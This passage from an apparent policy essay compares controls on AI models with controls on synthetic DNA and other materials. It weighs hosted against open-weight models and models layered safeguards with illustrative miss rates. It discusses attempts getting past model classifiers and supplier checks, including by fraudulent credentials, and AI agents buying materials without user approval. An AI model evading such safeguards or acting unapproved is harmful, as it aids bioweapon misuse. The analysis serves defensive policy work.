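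Some cases complicate this pattern. DNA suppliers could always refuse an order, but for twenty years no US law required them to screen orders, and many apparently didn't. Printer manufacturers are about as easy to find as kit sellers, but a printer can screen an object only by its shape. Britain's offence of possessing information useful to terrorists doesn't depend on a gatekeeper, though it can punish people who never planned an attack.

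The last column is nearly empty because only the precursor studies measured an effect on harm, and only for drugs. For the other controls, the evidence shows at most that people complied. A government deciding where to put an AI safeguard can therefore learn a good deal from these cases about enforcement, but very little about whether the safeguard would reduce harm.

### Whether materials are easier to control than information

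In the precursor studies, American states successfully restricted cold medicines, but drug use did not measurably fall, probably because imports replaced the lost supply. This counts against concluding from the table that governments can control materials, even if they cannot control information.

Defense Distributed is evidence against the second half, because it obeyed rules on information about as reliably as a company would obey a rule on chemicals. The rules were hard to enforce against everyone else who had the files.

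Who controls the supply largely determines whether a government can enforce a rule, and how easily wrongdoers can find substitutes largely determines whether enforcing it protects anybody. Both therefore matter more than whether the rule covers a file or a chemical.

Controls on materials have a lasting advantage over controls on files because people have to keep buying materials. The 2022 rule on gun kits could not recall the kits already sold, but it applied to every later sale. A late rule on a file can reach only people who don't have the file yet, and anyone who already has it might pass it on to them.

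The hardest thing to control would be something that anyone can copy and that has no substitute. A newly published open-weight model that was far better at biology than every other model would meet both conditions, while a popular gun file does not, because similar designs exist. Stopping the model's release could therefore matter more than stopping any single gun file, but it would be too late once the model was published.

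### A hosted model as a supplier, an open-weight model as a file

The provider of a hosted model resembles a DNA supplier because it sees the customer's request and can refuse it. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The company blocked the accounts (McPhillips 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). The publisher of a laboratory manual would never have known about such readers. The cases show that a provider can notice this kind of use and act on it, but they do not show that Anthropic prevented five attacks, because the same research can have a lawful purpose.

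An AI provider may also learn more about a customer's purpose than a supplier does. Edward You represented the FBI when US officials were preparing the 2010 guidance on DNA orders. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), he recalls that the officials needed to know what people were ordering and with what intent, but did much less about intent. A conversation with a hosted model can reveal intent because users often explain what they are trying to do, though they can lie, as they can to a supplier.

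However, the supplier can hold a suspicious order for days while an employee contacts the customer. A chatbot user expects an answer within seconds, so software has to make nearly all the decisions. The provider also can't take an answer back once the user has read it.

An open-weight model resembles a published design file. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, an essay on US policy, notes that once people have downloaded such a model, there is "no company to refuse the request". *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right points, because developers lose control of a model when they publish it. The dispute over gun files suggests that one such point is before publication.

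A gun file describes one gun, whereas a model can produce instructions for things its developer never considered. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

### How AI answers differ from design files

A design file is the same for everyone who downloads it, but a model writes a new answer for each user. Someone in the whistle town can tell a model what plastic they have and how loud the whistle should be, and get a design to suit. A provider therefore can't rely on a list of forbidden files, like the library of gun designs that New York may build, and has to judge what each answer would help the user do.

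When a model tailors its answers to a user, the exchange is also more like the three-hour lesson Christopher Arthur gave than the manuals he sold. A US court might therefore treat a long conversation with a model more seriously than a published text, if it found that a person or company had the necessary knowledge or intent.

A model can also correct the user's mistakes. People who lack practical skill often get stuck when working from a manual, because it can't explain why their experiment failed. Wormuth notes that AI now outperforms many virologists with doctorates on questions about technical laboratory skills. But answering such questions is easier than doing the work, and in the 2025 laboratory trial, access to AI did not help more novices complete the central tasks. Employees of Sentinel Bio, which helped fund that trial, wrote IFP's field guide. The guide predicts that the trial is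 more likely than not to be the last null result of its kind.

A model's ability to troubleshoot also gives a hosted provider more chances to notice misuse, because a person who needs help with each failed step has to keep coming back and describing what happened. Someone working from a manual, or from an open-weight model on their own computer, can fail repeatedly without anyone else knowing.

AI outputs also span a far wider range of subjects. New Jersey's law covers gun files, and NIST's list will cover DNA and RNA sequences. The biological list has some natural limits, since only about 1,400 known viruses, bacteria and fungi cause human disease, according to IFP, and a small fraction of those threaten public health, agriculture or national security. Nobody could list every dangerous request a person might make of a general-purpose model, so providers have to concentrate on the subjects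 where a harmful answer could do the most damage.

Some dangerous AI outputs can be used without any material that a government could usefully restrict. A cyberattack, for example, may need only software and an ordinary internet connection. There is no supplier who could refuse an order, as a chemical or DNA company can, so a safeguard in the model may be the last one before the attacked system's own defences.

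AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, can also place orders. A gun file has no effect until someone prints it, but an agent with access to a user's accounts could go from writing a plan to buying the materials without the user approving each step. The controls on designs and materials would still exist, but a person might no longer have to decide whether to go on.

DNA suppliers designed their customer checks for people, but they could adapt them by requiring a named person to accept legal responsibility for every order, including those an AI agent places. The provider of a hosted agent could also make it ask for the user's approval before buying certain materials. The provider might have a record of both the plan and the purchase, which would give investigators more information than most shops could.

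Businesses that perform experiments for distant customers need similar checks because they can supply some of the manual skill that novices lack. In November 2026, Monrad and colleagues announced that Sentinel Bio was starting a programme on such services, including contract research firms and automated laboratories, and on physical materials such as live pathogens.

### Safeguards at the model

People who accept these comparisons still disagree about where the main safeguard should be. Anthropic and OpenAI already build many of their safeguards into or around the model, and some of their critics want the law to require such safeguards. In September 2026, ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations in a letter to the US Senate (ARI 2026). They asked for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits of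 advanced models. They also wanted states to stay free to go further than Congress.

The best argument for placing safeguards at the model is that they can cover biology, chemistry and computer security together, and can act before the user has bought anything. They also put the cost on the company that profits from the model.

At present, though, much depends on that company's own choices. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, objected in response to Anthropic's September report that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026). An audit could show the public whether a company's safeguards work as well as it believes, much as NIST's tests should for DNA screening.

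Safeguards on chatbots also don't cover biological design tools, which are specialised AI models that help scientists design molecules such as proteins. Only 3% of these tools had any safety measures in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. The same article cites an investigation that classed 13 tools as high-risk, eight of them open-source. A rule for hosted providers would come too late for those eight because their code is already public.

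### Controls on materials and tools

IFP and Sentinel Bio put more emphasis on controlling synthetic DNA. A supplier's check works the same way whether the customer learned from a textbook, a hosted model or an open-weight model with no safeguards, so it would still help if every model's safeguards failed.

Controls on synthetic DNA are partly meant to delay misuse while better defences are prepared. Vaccines and protective equipment are a more lasting defence against a pandemic, but take years to develop and distribute. IFP points out that even the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, left low-income countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. The price of DNA no longer delays misuse much, because DNA has become about 300 times cheaper since the poliovirus experiment of 2002.

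The checks cost little by comparison. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent. That estimate is as uncertain as RAND Europe's. The evidence that buyers can push suppliers to screen is firmer. At least one German supplier adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

Benchtop synthesizers need their own controls. The Institute for Progress report *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* recommends a security certificate for the machines and standard checks on the chemicals they use. It also argues that encryption could make central screening possible even for machines with no internet connection. Manufacturers could add this capability more cheaply now than after thousands of machines are in use.

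The main weakness of these controls is that each covers one kind of danger. DNA screening does nothing about explosives or computer attacks, and the drug studies show how quickly a controlled material can lose its importance. Monrad and colleagues reported in November that technical advances over the previous six months had made screening of gene-length DNA insufficient on its own. They want to extend screening to shorter pieces, but said they would give even a measure they had long supported lower priority if it stopped working. That is a good reason for a law to let regulators update the technical rules.

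### The June 2026 letter on DNA screening

On June 3, 2026, leaders of the biggest AI companies asked Congress to require DNA suppliers and the makers of synthesis machines to check sequences and customers. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed, as did Meta's chief AI officer. The text appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers would also keep records so that investigators could trace a dangerous order that got past the first check. The signers proposed no duties for AI developers.

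An obvious objection is that the AI companies were asking Congress to regulate another industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, described the danger as one the companies' own technology had helped create. DNA suppliers and their customers would pay for the checks, while AI companies could release more capable models with less fear of the consequences. The AI industry's later warnings about AI in general met similar suspicion. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies had to gain as they tried to shape the rules.

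The letter's signers gave a partial answer. They argued that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI, because scientists had recognised the problem decades earlier. They also acknowledged that the evidence about AI's present effect on biological threats is "genuinely mixed". Their argument is more credible because they include executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which sell DNA and would have to comply, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book that criticises exaggerated claims about AI.

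Screening DNA orders also costs fairly little, about £1 per order by the British estimate. Kraakman's work on gatekeepers suggests that the party best placed to prevent a harm need not be the one that created the risk. A DNA supplier can stop an order even if the customer never used AI.

The objection is more persuasive as a warning about the future. If legislators treated DNA screening as a reason to ask less of AI companies, the burden really would shift to DNA suppliers. Outsiders could check for this if AI companies published the share of dangerous biology requests their safeguards catch, using the same test before the US policy on DNA takes full effect in October 2027 and again a year later. A drop in that share might mean the companies had begun to rely on the suppliers.

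### Limits on releasing weights

The argument for limiting open-weight releases is that nobody can undo them. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, an essay otherwise sympathetic to minimal regulation, treats them as a special case for this reason.

Such limits can stop short of a complete ban. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of access that depend on how safe a developer has shown the model to be. Developers could share more capable models under the right conditions, but would withhold or restrict a model if there was a credible threat of misuse. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* gives supporters of openness a reason to accept clear thresholds: one major misuse could turn the public against open models altogether.

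Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general ban on open-weight models. After reports in July 2026 that US officials might forbid American companies to use Chinese open-weight models, some people accused Anthropic of wanting such a rule to protect its business. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on business use would be a poor defence against misuse, since a person planning an attack could still download the same model at home.

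The greatest difficulty for any American limit is that people can switch to foreign models. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin points out, so a US rule would bind developers who publish few of the best ones. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority instead, to give users an alternative to Chinese ones. That could help ordinary users and businesses, but someone looking for dangerous answers would have no reason to choose the safer model.

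Withholding a leading model's weights can still allow time to put other controls in place, though perhaps not much. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in computer security.

### Layers, and when they fail together

Other specialists want several kinds of safeguard at once. Wormuth, who signed the June letter, wrote the next day that a layered defence should include managed access, which limits who can use a sensitive tool, as well as DNA screening. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the government test biological design tools and develop a better, standardised DNA screening system. IFP also favours layers, because some risk would remain even if 90% of suppliers screened.

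Two imperfect checks can together miss fewer dangerous attempts than either would alone. Suppose that a hosted model's safeguards and a DNA supplier's checks each miss 20% of such attempts (an invented figure). Of 100 attempts, the model's safeguards stop 80. If the two checks are independent, the supplier stops 16 of the remaining 20, and 4 get through.

If the same attempts instead defeat both checks, all 20 that get past the model's safeguards also get past the supplier, and the second check adds nothing. The true result is probably somewhere between these two cases.

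| Share of the remaining 20 attempts that the supplier misses | Attempts that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent checks) | 4 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 100% (the same attempts defeat both) | 20 |

A model's classifier checks a conversation, while a DNA supplier checks a sequence and a customer, so the two checks should often fail for different reasons. But a shared credential can give them a common weakness. IFP proposes one that researchers could obtain once and show to both AI companies and DNA suppliers. It would save honest researchers a lot of paperwork and could reveal suspicious behaviour across several companies, but a person who obtained it by fraud could pass both customer checks. Each company would still need to examine what the person was asking for.

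Open-weight models weaken the first layer in another way. Only the supplier can stop someone who uses an open-weight model with no safeguards. If half of the people making these attempts used such a model, and the checks were independent, 4% of the attempts through the hosted model would succeed and 20% of the others, for an average of 12%. If limits on releasing weights cut the share using open models from a half to a quarter, the average would fall to 8%. In this example the limits help even though a quarter of people still use an open model, because more attempts have to pass two checks instead of one.

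Layered checks also cause more false alarms. If each check wrongly stopped one honest request in 100, and the mistakes were independent, a researcher who had to pass both would be stopped about twice in 100 attempts. A small laboratory with few publications could be stopped more often, because both companies might count the lack of evidence about its work against it.

Testing AI models and DNA suppliers separately can't show how well their safeguards work together. NIST plans trial attacks on DNA suppliers, and AI companies already test their own models, but each test measures the miss rate of only one check. To find out whether the combined miss rate is nearer 4% or 20%, testers would have to run the same attempts through both checks and count how many got past both.
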